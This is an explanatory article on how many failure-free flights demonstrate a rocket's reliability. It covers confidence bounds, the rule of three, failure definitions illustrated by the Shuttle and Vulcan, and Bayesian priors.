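# How many successful flights it takes to demonstrate a launch vehicle's reliability

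## What does it mean to demonstrate a rocket's reliability?

A launch vehicle is a rocket that carries a payload, such as a satellite or a crewed spacecraft, from the ground into orbit or beyond. Its reliability is the chance that a single flight succeeds. Engineers can estimate this from the design and from tests of the parts, or by flying the rocket and counting successes and failures. Flight results are the most direct evidence, but they accumulate slowly because most launch vehicles rarely fly and rarely fail. By September 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, a log that the astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps, listed 7,390 orbital launch attempts since the space age began, of which 403, or about one in eighteen, did not reach orbit.

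After a new rocket has flown four or twenty times without a failure, its owners would like to call it safe, and a sceptic will answer that it has hardly flown. Both have a point, and basic probability theory shows how much weight each deserves.

### A flight as a trial

Analysts typically model each flight in a launch record as a Bernoulli trial, meaning a trial that either succeeds or fails (Guarro, 2014, *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements*). The failure probability, p, is the chance that a single flight fails, and reliability is 1 minus p.

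Suppose a six on a die stands for a failed flight. Anyone can work out from a fair die's symmetry that the failure probability p is 1/6. A rocket has no such symmetry, so an observer can estimate its p only from the outcomes of its flights, which can mislead. Four rolls of a fair die produce no six 48% of the time, and someone who then divided the number of sixes by the number of rolls would put p at zero. Guarro warns that the ordinary estimate of a rocket's reliability, successes divided by flights, is likewise 100% for any vehicle that has not yet failed. Longer records are more informative. The chance of rolling a fair die 24 times without a six is only 1.3%, so after such a run it is hard to keep suspecting that the die shows a six one time in six.

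A failure-free record is a number n of trials in which nobody observed the failure in question. Statisticians use such a record to rule out values of p, the probability of failure in each trial, that would give it less than a 5% chance of occurring. Four flights without a failure rule out every p above about 53%, since a vehicle that fails 53% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing all four. The rocket's reliability could therefore be as low as 47%. This figure is its demonstrated reliability, the lowest reliability that the flight record supports at a stated confidence level, in this case 95%. For longer records, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on p at about 3/n.

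The confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct bound. Imagine many inspectors, each with a differently loaded die, who all roll a fixed number of times and apply the same rule, extended to cover records that contain failures. At a confidence level of 95%, at least 95 in every hundred will announce a bound that holds for their die. This is different from saying "there is a 95% chance that this rocket's reliability is above 47%", which would also require a view, formed before the first flight, of how reliable such rockets tend to be. A demonstrated reliability is close to meaningless without its confidence level, because the same four flights demonstrate a reliability of 84% if the confidence level is lowered to 50%, which allows the method to be wrong up to half the time.

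Guarro notes that people in the industry commonly use "demonstrated reliability" more loosely, to mean the plain success ratio. The two senses give similar numbers for a vehicle with hundreds of flights, but for one with four flights, all successful, the success ratio is 100% and the stricter figure is 47%.

### What counts as a failure

These numbers are meaningful only if failure is defined. On 15 November 2026, the American launch company United Launch Alliance lost a Vulcan rocket carrying 40 Amazon satellites. Smith (2026) reported in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* that an anomaly ten minutes into the flight kept the satellites from reaching orbit. Wall (2026) reported in *ULA lost a Vulcan Centaur rocket 10 minutes after launch* that the trouble began with low booster performance just after liftoff. CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet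 satellites* (2026) described the loss as the company's "first outright failure".

The qualifier "outright" is needed because *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) lists one of the company's Atlas V flights, from June 2007, among the launches that went wrong. A propellant leak made its second stage underperform, but the payload still reached its final orbit.

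Their survey, made largely at NASA's Ames Research Center, covers 795 American orbital launches between 1980 and 2015. They found what they call a launch vehicle error in 52 of them. In 31 of these the payload never reached orbit, in 13 it reached the wrong one, and in 8 it reached the intended orbit but not as planned, or arrived there damaged. The failure rate is 3.9% if only the launches that never reached orbit count as failures, and 6.5% if all 52 do.

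Some flights are hard to classify as successes or failures. In August 2000, a Delta III rocket carried a dummy payload to a high point of 11,174 miles instead of the desired 12,637. Boeing, which wanted to prove the rocket after two earlier failures, declared a complete success. Go and colleagues largely agreed, recording only a "minor error". In October 2012, a Falcon 9 lost one of its nine first-stage engines. The other eight burned longer and NASA's cargo reached the International Space Station, but the rocket no longer had the fuel reserve it needed to deliver a second payload, a communications satellite, which fell back into the atmosphere two days later. Go and colleagues count the flight as a failure.

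Worldwide totals differ in the same way. In *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (2001), Chang found 390 failures in 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999. McDowell's log has 403 up to September 2026, including 14 from 2025 and 2026. He therefore has 389 up to the end of 2024, one fewer than Chang found by 1999, so they must be counting different things. Chang includes launches that significantly shortened a satellite's working life. McDowell's 403 includes only launches that did not reach orbit, and he puts those that stranded a satellite in a uselessly low orbit in a separate category.

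When a rocket carries people, the probability of losing the mission differs from the probability of losing the crew, and NASA has set separate limits for the two in its crewed programmes. They differ mainly because of the abort system, which pulls the crew clear of a failing rocket. Go and colleagues point out that a vehicle that fails rarely but explodes when it does can be more dangerous to its crew than one that fails more often but less violently. Judging crew safety from a record of successful launches therefore also requires knowing what happens to the crew when a launch fails.

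### Why rockets are hard to test

Short records prove little, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the official inquiry into the second loss of a Space Shuttle, begins by explaining why it is so difficult to build longer ones. Aircraft designers could raise performance gradually. They started at the Wright brothers' tens of miles per hour and went a little faster each time they were comfortable with the last step, until a research aircraft reached 4,520 mph in 1967. A rocket bound for orbit has to exceed about 17,500 mph or it falls back to Earth, so it must deliver its full performance on its first flight, which for most rockets has also been the last. Designers can vary only the weight of the payload.

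Rockets also fly rarely. The Board counted just over 4,500 orbital launch attempts between 1957 and 2003. In the first fifty years of aviation, manufacturers built more than a million aircraft, and most of those flew many times. The Board estimated that rockets of all types and countries still failed between 2% and 5% of the time. A failure rate that low is hard to detect in a small number of flights. Even with p at 5%, the top of that range, a vehicle has about a 60% chance of completing its first ten flights without a failure.

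Test flights are also expensive. NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* gives the average cost of preparing and launching a Shuttle mission in fiscal year 2010 as about $775 million. A hundred test flights would have cost $77.5 billion at that average, compared with $113.7 billion for the whole programme over its lifetime. They would also have taken about eleven years at the 1985 pace of nine missions a year.

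The Falcon 9 has partly escaped this problem. Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026) reports that SpaceX flew the rocket 165 times in 2025, more than the Shuttle flew in three decades. But a new rocket starts with no flights, whoever builds it, and its early customers have to decide whether to use it before it has a long record.

The Shuttle had no uncrewed test flight to orbit, which the Board calls a significant change from earlier American spacecraft. NASA instead tested the main engines, boosters, tank and orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew) separately on the ground and used analytical models to certify the assembled system. It also released an orbiter from the back of a Boeing 747 to show that it could glide and land. The complete system first flew to orbit on 12 April 1981, with two astronauts aboard.

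### The Shuttle's flight record

NASA treated the Shuttle's first four missions as test flights. When the fourth landed, on 4 July 1982, President Reagan announced that the Shuttle would be "fully operational" from the next flight on. The Board gives two reasons for the timing. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as experimental, and Europe's new Ariane rocket was competing for satellite launches. Neither reason concerns the flight data, and the Board judged that the Shuttle was still at an early stage of flight testing.

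Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, on the Space Shuttle's 25th mission. NASA's *STS-107* records the next loss, on the 113th mission, when Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before it was due to land. All seven crew members died in each accident. The fleet made its last landing in July 2011, after 135 missions.

| Missions | Number | Outcome |
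|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4 | Test flights, all successful |
| 5 to 24 | 20 | Operational flights, all successful |
| 25 | 1 | Challenger and crew lost during ascent |
| 26 to 112 | 87 | All successful |
| 113 | 1 | Columbia and crew lost during re-entry |
| 114 to 135 | 22 | All successful |

"Successful" in the table means that the orbiter and its crew came home. By that definition, there were 24 successes before Challenger, 87 between the two accidents, and 133 in all. Go and colleagues count three failures because they include a flight in July 1985 on which a faulty temperature sensor shut down a main engine, leaving the crew in a lower orbit than planned. Chang, writing before the Columbia accident, counted only the Challenger accident. A count of launches that fell short of orbit would also omit Columbia, which had reached its intended orbit. For crew safety, the count is two failures.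 The Shuttle had no crew escape system, so losing an orbiter in flight meant losing its crew. NASA accepted that design because it believed the Shuttle would be far safer than any other spacecraft.

### What the simple model assumes

The arithmetic for the die also applies to rockets if three assumptions hold, as they do for a die rolled in plain view. The value of p must be the same on every flight, flights must be independent (the outcome of one does not change the odds of another), and observers must notice every failure.

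A constant p requires the same vehicle doing the same job under the same conditions. Guarro says that real launch systems generally do not satisfy this, since missions differ and designs change. NASA, for example, altered the Shuttle during the 32 months between its 25th and 26th flights. Conditions can also change while the design stays the same. Go and colleagues put the air temperature at Challenger's last launch at 38°F, while the lowest in the programme's earlier experience was 53°F.

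Guarro (2018), in *Launch Vehicle Reliability and Risk Metrics*, examined 37 failures in 597 missions since 1981 and found no evidence that any of them came from a part that broke at random. The known causes were errors in design or production. A fatal flaw of that kind is already either present or absent when the vehicle is on the pad, so chance does not decide the outcome at liftoff. A rocket's failure probability is perhaps better understood as how often such an error gets through the process of designing, building and preparing it.

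Independence is hard to check even in hindsight. On two successive flights of the Taurus XL, in 2009 and 2011, the nose fairing, the shell that protects the satellite during ascent, did not come off, and the extra weight kept the payload from reaching orbit. The similarity suggested a single flaw, but the hardware had burned up, and in 2017 Go and colleagues still wrote that the root causes appeared to lie in different components. In 2019 NASA's Launch Services Program announced that both failures came from faulty aluminium in the joints that should have split the fairing open. The supplier had falsified its test certificates. Because the two failures shared a cause, the flights count as less than two independent trials.

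An exploding rocket is hard to overlook, but governments have hidden some failures. Chang writes that the Soviet Union treated its launch failures as state secrets, and that many became known in the West only after 1991. Damage that almost ends a flight is less obvious. In July 1999, a pin came loose in one of Columbia's main engines during ascent and tore open three cooling tubes, which leaked hydrogen. An electrical short also knocked out the primary controllers of two engines, which ran on their backups for the rest of the ascent. Without those backups, Go and colleagues write, the crew would have faced two engine shutdowns and a very risky abort. The mission met all its objectives and is one of the 87 successes in the table.

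## How many flights without a failure support a given failure rate?

If the simple model's three assumptions hold, the chance that a rocket completes one flight is 1 − p. The chance that it completes two is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that it completes n in a row is (1 − p)^n. A rocket that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of completing ten flights in a row, a 12% chance of completing twenty and a 4% chance of completing thirty.

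### The exact bound

As the run of successes grows, a p of 10% becomes harder to believe. The confidence level, C, fixes the point at which an observer gives it up, which is when the chance of the record falls below 1 − C. The largest p that survives is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the upper bound on the failure probability:

p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

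The demonstrated reliability, R, is 1 minus the upper limit on the failure rate, p. For n flights without a failure at confidence level C, R = (1 − C)^(1/n). *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023) uses this form. After 20 flights without a failure, the demonstrated reliability at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/20), or 86.1%, so p could be as high as 13.9%.

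In *Letters to the Editor* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne made an easy mistake when he gave the 95% upper bound on the failure rate as 1 − 0.95^(1/n). The statisticians he was writing to corrected the 0.95 to 0.05. His version gives the failure rate at which n flights without a failure would be 95% likely. For 20 flights that is 0.26%, which is too low to serve as an upper limit, because a rocket with a 3% failure rate would also complete 20 flights without a failure more than half the time.

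Another possible mistake is to use a two-sided interval instead of a one-sided one. Many statistical programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance that p is above the interval and a 2.5% chance that it is below. With no failures, the lower end is zero, so p cannot be below it and the second 2.5% is unused. Breitung and Maes (2015) point out in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* that this makes the interval longer than it should be. After 100 flights without a failure, the two-sided upper limit on p is 3.6% and the one-sided limit is 3.0%. All the figures below are one-sided.

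*Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) traces the method to engineers at Western Electric and Bell Telephone in the 1920s, who wanted to know from a small sample whether a shipment of components was as good as earlier ones. Benedict, who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote about explosive devices that work only once, so every test destroys the item. Many were special designs with no earlier shipments to compare them with.

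Five tests without a failure demonstrate a reliability of at least 50% at 97% confidence, 80% at 67% confidence, or 99% at 5% confidence. A supplier who quotes the reliability without the confidence level can therefore choose whichever figure looks best.

### The rule of three

The exact bound needs a calculator, but a good approximation does not. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

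n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p. Cook notes in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* that the error is only on the order of p squared. So n × p is about 2.996, and p is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. It would be 4.6 at 99%, 1.6 at 80%, and 0.7 at 50%.

Doctors made the rule well known. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and its origin is unknown. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to a wide readership in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. By 1995 surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them in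 *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication rate of zero in n patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/n.

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the 3/n rule for n above 30, where it overstates the exact bound by about 5% or less. Below that it becomes too pessimistic. Browne calculated that 3/n is 7.8% too high at 20 trials and at least 20% too high below nine. For four flights it gives 75%, where the exact answer is 53%, and for two flights it gives 150%, which is impossible. Jovanovic and Levy's *A Look at the Rule of Three* (1997) examines the rule's accuracy in small samples, and one of its alternatives, 3/(n + 1), is somewhat more accurate. Browne found by trial and error that 3/(n + 1.7) stays within about 1% of the exact bound from three trials upwards. For four flights it gives 52.6%.

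The bound applies to whatever counts as one trial. Cook gives the example of a book in which a proofreader has found no errors: 200 clean pages limit the error rate per page, while 200 clean sentences limit only the rate per sentence, which is a much weaker statement about the book. Dividing each rocket flight into smaller trials likewise adds no evidence about the reliability of the whole flight. Twenty flights of a rocket with nine engines are 180 engine firings, and if none has failed, the bound on p for a single firing is 1.7%. But all nine engines have to work, so the bound for a flight is about 14%, the same as the bound from counting the 20 flights directly.

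### How many flights a target requires

An agency or customer usually starts from the other end, with a reliability to be met, and asks how many flights would show it. Solving R^n = 1 − C for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

rounded up to a whole flight. Engineers call this the success run theorem, and Quality Digest describes it as one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing.

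| Reliability to demonstrate | Failure probability | Flights at 95% confidence | Flights at 80% confidence | Flights at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 29 | 16 | 7 |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 | 32 | 14 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 161 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,609 | 693 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 161,000 | about 69,000 |

Demonstrating a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many flights. At the Falcon 9's 2025 pace of 165 flights a year, 299 flights would take less than two years and 2,995 would take about eighteen. Three hundred thousand flights is about forty times the number of orbital launches ever attempted. For ground tests of explosive devices, Benedict calculated that showing 99.9% reliability at only 70% confidence would use up about 1,200 devices for each type of destructive test, which he thought would often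 cost too much.

Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 80% cuts the required number of flights to a little over half, and lowering it to 50% cuts the number to less than a quarter. At 50% confidence, demonstrating 95% reliability takes 14 flights, a number that also appears in NASA's certification rules. However, a lower confidence level lets more unreliable rockets pass. A rocket just short of 95% reliability has about a 5% chance of completing the 59 flights required at 95% confidence without a failure, a 19% chance of completing the 32 required at 80%, and a 49% chance of completing the 14 required at 50%.

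### What a failure costs

When the record contains failures, the same reasoning applies, but the observer has to add up the chances of every record at least as good as the one that occurred. With one failure in n flights, that means the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 1 − C

This equation has no simple solution for p, so people solve it by computer or look up the answer in a table. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a manual for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, tabulates the results. For 500 trials at 95% confidence, the upper bound is about 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

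The first failure therefore raises the bound by a little more than half. By comparison, it raises the plain estimate, failures divided by flights, from zero to 1/n, which Cook describes in *First time seeing a rare event* as an infinite relative increase. But a failure still greatly increases the number of flights needed. Demonstrating 95% reliability at 95% confidence takes 59 flights with no failures, 93 with one and 124 with two. For 99% reliability at the same confidence, the numbers are 299, 473 and 628. A failure lowers the demonstrated reliability more when the record is shorter. Joshi's tables show it falling from 97.0% to 95.3% when one of 100 trials fails, but from 86.1% to 78.4% when one of 20 does.

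These figures assume that the maker and the customer agreed on the length of the test in advance. Suppose they agreed on 59 flights, the rocket failed once, and the customer then let the maker continue to 93. A rocket with a failure rate of 5% would have a 4.8% chance of passing at the first attempt and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension. The actual confidence level is then about 92.5%, although the record of one failure in 93 flights would look the same if they had planned a 93-flight test from the start.

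### Misreadings of the bound

With a clean record, people can make the mistake of taking p as zero, or the opposite mistake of taking the upper bound as the best estimate. Breitung and Maes begin with an example of the first, a Canadian broadcast from 2013 in which someone declared the safety of a set of gas pipeline joints "absolute" because none had ever failed.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the risk of the old one. The bound is this high only because so few patients have received the new agent, and it does not mean that the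 new agent is probably twelve times as dangerous. An agent exactly as safe as the old one would produce no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the result is hardly evidence of a difference between the two.

Several formulas aim to give a single best estimate, and their results are all well below the exact 95% bound, which is 13.9% for 20 clean flights. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, compare some of them and propose their own, roughly 1/(2.5n), which gives 2% for 20 clean flights. A formula from explosives testing, which picks the p that would give a clean record a 50% chance, gives 3.4%, and 1/(n + 2), which assumes that every p was equally likely beforehand, gives 4.5%.

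The difference between a bound and an estimate matters most when the number is used in a further calculation. Suppose a rocket has nine different critical parts, and each has passed 20 tests without a failure. The 95% upper bound on each part's failure probability is 13.9%. If the parts fail independently, and as often in flight as in testing, the 95% bound for all nine together is also 13.9%. An engineer who treated 13.9% as the estimate for each part would instead conclude that the rocket fails 74% of the time. That would require all nine parts to be as bad as their records allow, in which case the chance of nine clean records would be about 2 in a trillion. Benedict had a version of this problem with systems built from many explosive devices. He calculated each component's reliability at about 70% confidence, which gave fair approximations for simple systems.

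A high estimate can also be the less cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-positive rate is taken to be zero, she certainly had the disorder. With the upper bound of 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had it drops to about 2%, because a positive result is weaker evidence when false positives are more common. For a parent deciding whether to act, the upper bound is therefore the less cautious choice, since it makes the disorder seem less likely.

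Even specialists misstate what the confidence level means. Joshi defines it as "the probability that the actual reliability is at least r". The fair die that shows no six in 24 rolls is a counterexample. The 95% upper bound on its chance of a six is 11.7%, but the true chance is 16.7%, so the probability that the true chance lies below the bound is zero rather than 95%.

Quigley and Revie raise a related objection. The 95% confidence level describes a procedure applied whatever the flight record turns out to be, but analysts often choose the zero-failure formula only after seeing that there were no failures. Among rockets that fail 60% of the time, only 2.6% complete four flights without a failure, so the method is wrong about very few of them. But for each of those, the upper bound on the failure rate is 53%, which is too low. Someone who looks only at rockets with clean records therefore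 has no guarantee that 95% of the bounds are right.

Eddings, the other letter-writer, interprets the 95% bound without relying on repeated trials. A perfect rocket would be certain to produce a record with no failures, while a rocket with its failure rate p at the bound would have a one-in-twenty chance of doing so. Every value of p below the bound therefore makes the record at least one-twentieth as likely as a perfect rocket would. This comparison measures only how well each value fits the flights. How plausible the value was beforehand depends on prior knowledge.

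### How often a good rocket fails the test

The confidence level limits the customer's risk of accepting a bad rocket, but it doesn't limit the risk that a good rocket will fail the test. A rocket with a true reliability of 99% has one-fifth the failure rate that the 95% requirement permits, yet it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 flights. For a rocket that is 98% reliable, that chance is 70%.

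At every level of required reliability, a rocket that is better than required can still fail a 95% confidence test. When the requirement is strict, a rocket with half the permitted failure probability fails the test about 78% of the time, and one with a tenth of it fails about 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a rocket needs a failure probability of about 1/58 of the permitted figure.

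A test that allows some failures is fairer but requires more flights. The table gives a rocket's chance of passing each of three tests that demonstrate 95% reliability at 95% confidence.

| Test | True p of 1% | True p of 2% | True p of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 flights, no failures | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 93 flights, at most one failure | 76% | 44% | 5% |
| 124 flights, at most two failures | 87% | 55% | 5% |

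The last column barely changes, so the customer is about equally safe with all three tests. The longer tests are better at telling a good rocket from a mediocre one, but most launch programmes cannot afford them. Failing a zero-failure test is therefore weak evidence that a rocket falls short. With one failure in 59 flights, the demonstration has not succeeded, but the plain estimate of p is still only 1.7%.

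### A worked example

Sandpiper, a fictional rocket, has flown 20 times without a failure. A customer requires 95% reliability at 95% confidence. The customer and the launch provider agree that a flight fails if the payload does not reach its planned orbit.

The maker first calculates the reliability that Sandpiper's 20 flights without a failure already demonstrate. Dividing ln 0.05, which is −2.996, by 20 gives −0.150, and raising e to that power gives 0.861, so the demonstrated reliability is 86.1% at 95% confidence. The maker could advertise 96.6% from the same flights at 50% confidence, but the customer has specified 95% confidence. A rocket with a p of 5%, which is less reliable than the advertised figure, would still complete 20 flights without a failure 36% of the time.

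The target in the table of required flights is 59, so Sandpiper needs 39 more without a failure. At ten launches a year, this will take almost four years. Suppose Sandpiper's true failure probability is 2%. It would comfortably meet the requirement, but would have only a 45% chance of completing the next 39 flights without a failure.

Flight 40 fails, so the plain estimate of p is now one in 40, or 2.5%, which happens to be close to the true value. Solving the equation for one failure gives an upper bound of 11.3%. The demonstrated reliability drops from 92.6% after flight 39 to 88.7%, about the same as after 25 flights without a failure.

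If p stays the same after the failure, the maker can ask to continue to 93 flights. Sandpiper would then need 53 more successes in a row, which would take more than five years of launches and has a 34% chance of happening. Because the two sides had originally agreed on 59 flights, the customer would also have to accept about 92.5% confidence. Alternatively, the customer could relax the requirement to 80% confidence, which allows one failure in 59 flights. Sandpiper would then need 19 more successes and would have a 68% chance of getting them, but a rocket with a p of 5% would do at least as well over 59 flights 20% of the time.

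## What does prior knowledge add to a short record?

After 20 clean flights, the upper bound on Sandpiper's failure probability is 13.9%, whether its maker had never built a rocket before or had already flown a dozen successful designs, because the calculation uses only the flight record. Most customers would want to treat the two makers differently, and Bayesian statistics lets them do so with numbers. In *Bayesian Statistics*, Botts (2025) explains to reliability engineers that the approach treats a probability as a degree of belief. A Bayesian can therefore say that there is a 95% chance that p lies below some value, which a confidence level does not allow. But the Bayesian must first state a prior, which is what they believed about p before counting the flights. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the record to give the posterior, which is what they should believe afterwards.

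### The likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer is sure that a new rocket fails either one time in 25 or one time in 100,000. It then completes 24 successful flights, as many as the Shuttle did before the Challenger accident. The chance of that record is 37.5% at the higher failure rate and 99.98% at the lower one, so the record is 2.7 times as likely at the lower rate. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other.

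For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

An observer who began with even odds now gives the rocket a 73% chance of being the safer kind, or odds of 2.7 to 1. An observer who began by giving it a 1% chance now gives it 2.6%. Both have used the evidence correctly, but 24 flights are too few to overcome their initial disagreement.

The same 24 flights are much more useful for identifying a bad rocket than for distinguishing a good one from an excellent one. Twenty-four straight successes are about 10 times as likely if p is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 10, but only 1.24 times as likely at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 100, and 1.02 times as likely at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 1,000. A failure is far more informative, because a rocket that fails one time in 25 is 4,000 times as likely to fail on its next flight as one that fails one time in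 100,000. It would take about 200 successes to cancel the effect of one failure on the comparison between those two rockets.

### Updating a beta distribution

Since p can be anything between 0 and 1, the prior is a curve showing how much belief each value gets. Bayes' rule multiplies the height of the curve at each p by (1 − p)^n, the chance of n successes in a row, then rescales the curve so that total belief is again 100%. The multiplication barely lowers the curve where p is near zero but removes most of its height where p is large.

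Analysts usually choose a beta distribution for the prior because the multiplication then needs no computer. The height of a Beta(a, b) curve is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). Multiplying by (1 − p)^n only adds n to the second exponent, so after n successes Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n). A failure multiplies the curve by p and adds 1 to a. Winkler and colleagues interpret the two numbers as a record that the observer imagines having already seen, with a failures and b successes. The sum a + b is then the weight of the prior, measured in flights. After n real successes the mean of the posterior, which is also the chance that the next flight fails, is

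a/(a + b + n)

The table applies this to 24 successes, and then to a failure on the 25th flight.

| Prior | Mean before any flight | Mean after 24 successes | Mean if flight 25 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 1 in 2 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 14 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys' prior | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 17 |
| Beta(1, 24) | 1 in 25 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 25 |
| Beta(1, 99,999) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,024 | 1 in 50,000 |

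The uniform prior, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century, gives an estimated failure probability of 1/(n + 2) after n flights without a failure. Yoo and Kim (2020), in *A Study on the Estimation of Launch Success Probability*, apply Laplace's estimate to the Falcon Heavy, which had flown three times without a failure by the end of 2019, and get a success probability of 80%. Jeffreys' prior puts more belief near 0 and 1 and less in the middle. It has half the weight of the uniform prior, so flight results change the estimate more.

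The third prior could belong to someone who expects a new rocket to fail about as often as existing ones. This person starts with an estimated failure rate of 1 in 25, while the user of Jeffreys' prior starts with 1 in 2, but after 24 successes their estimates are almost the same. The failure separates them again because it raises the estimate more under Jeffreys' prior, which has the weight of one flight, than under the third prior, which has the weight of 25.

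A short record hardly changes the last prior. With a = 1, a mean of 1 in 100,000 requires b to be 99,999, which amounts to claiming as much knowledge as someone who had watched about 100,000 successful flights. Another 24 successes make no visible difference. A failure on flight 25 only doubles the estimated failure probability, to 1 in 50,000, whereas the observer who began with even odds between two values would now be 1,500 to 1 in favour of the higher one. The results differ because this prior gives practically no probability to values as high as 1 in 25, so no short record can make them likely.

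A prior with the same mean of 1 in 100,000 could carry the weight of only a single flight, and its mean would then jump to 1 in 26 after the failure. Such a prior would suit someone who is almost certain that the rocket is perfect but slightly suspects that it is hopeless. An expert who gives only an expected failure probability has therefore not specified the prior's weight.

### Why no prior is neutral without failures

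Statisticians call the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior "noninformative" because people use them to keep their own opinions out of the result. The choice between them hardly matters when a record contains many successes and failures. A clean record, however, has no failures to add to a, so a comes entirely from the prior. The posterior mean is roughly a/n, so reducing a from 1 (uniform) to 0.5 (Jeffreys') roughly halves the estimate. For the same 24 flights, the estimate is 1 in 26 with the uniform prior and 1 in 50 with Jeffreys'. There is a 95% chance that p is below 11.3% with the uniform prior, and below 7.6% with Jeffreys'.

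Winkler and colleagues examined the symmetric priors Beta(a, a), with a between 0 and 1. Depending on a, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability p can be anywhere from almost zero to 23.8% after ten trials without a failure, and from almost zero to 13.3% after 20. As a gets smaller, the prior concentrates more of its probability near 0 and 1. A record without failures then eliminates the probability near 1 and leaves the probability near 0, so the observer becomes confident that failures are extremely rare after very little data. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective when the standard priors disagree this much. They add that all these priors assign a 50% probability to p being above 50%, which few people would accept for a new drug, or for a new rocket from an established maker.

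### Candid and cautious priors

They recommend a candid prior, which includes everything the observer knows. For the new contrast agent, they suppose that doctors set the prior mean at the old agent's risk of 0.15%, a natural starting point, and are 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgements and carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean falls to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%.

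Winkler and colleagues also used a candid prior for the screening test on Smith's daughter. An upper bound on the test's false-positive rate had given her about a 2% chance of having the disorder. After consulting medical experts, they chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, which they updated with the 13,000 correct negatives to Beta(1, 13,999). The mean false-positive rate is then 1 in 14,000, and her chance of having the disorder is 5.3%, almost three times as high. Because a cautious input can distort later calculations, they want the analyst to report the whole posterior and let the decision-maker choose how careful to be.

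The contrast-agent example also shows how an openly stated prior can go wrong. The posterior mean is about a seventh of the old agent's risk, although 167 patients without an adverse event provide little evidence of a difference between the two agents. Most of the fall comes from the shape of the prior. With a = 0.042, the prior put about 80% probability on risks below a tenth of the old agent's, while a small probability of much higher risks kept its mean at 0.15%. A prior with the same mean and a = 1 would have given a posterior mean of 0.12% after the same 167 patients. Doctors who had agreed only to the mean and the 95% limit might be surprised that the prior put so much probability on risks below a tenth of the old agent's.

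The more general objection is that an informative prior can bring in the conclusion. When a = 1, the 95% limit on p is about 3/(n + b), so an imagined success counts exactly as much as a real one. A maker who starts from Beta(1, 299) can announce 99% reliability at the 95% level without launching anything. The formula works equally well for a prior that rests on evidence and for one that rests on hope. Bayesians can answer that a stated prior is at least open to inspection, and that a doubtful customer can repeat the calculation with a different one. That answer is convincing only if the maker can show where the imagined flights came from. (Some assessors of safety-critical software avoid the problem by calculating with the worst prior that fits the few beliefs they can defend.)

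### Priors from other rockets

The record of earlier rockets is the best available source of imagined flights for a new one. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports a failure rate of more than 5% for orbital launches, with no significant improvement in fifty years. Old launches should therefore still be a fair guide to new ones, at least for the industry as a whole.

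Guikema and Paté-Cornell published an early version of this approach in 2004. According to Yoo and Kim, the 2004 method started with a uniform prior and updated it twice with launch histories, and anyone could use the resulting distribution as the prior for a rocket that had not flown. They object that the method cannot take into account a particular rocket's own reliability or its resemblance to earlier models.

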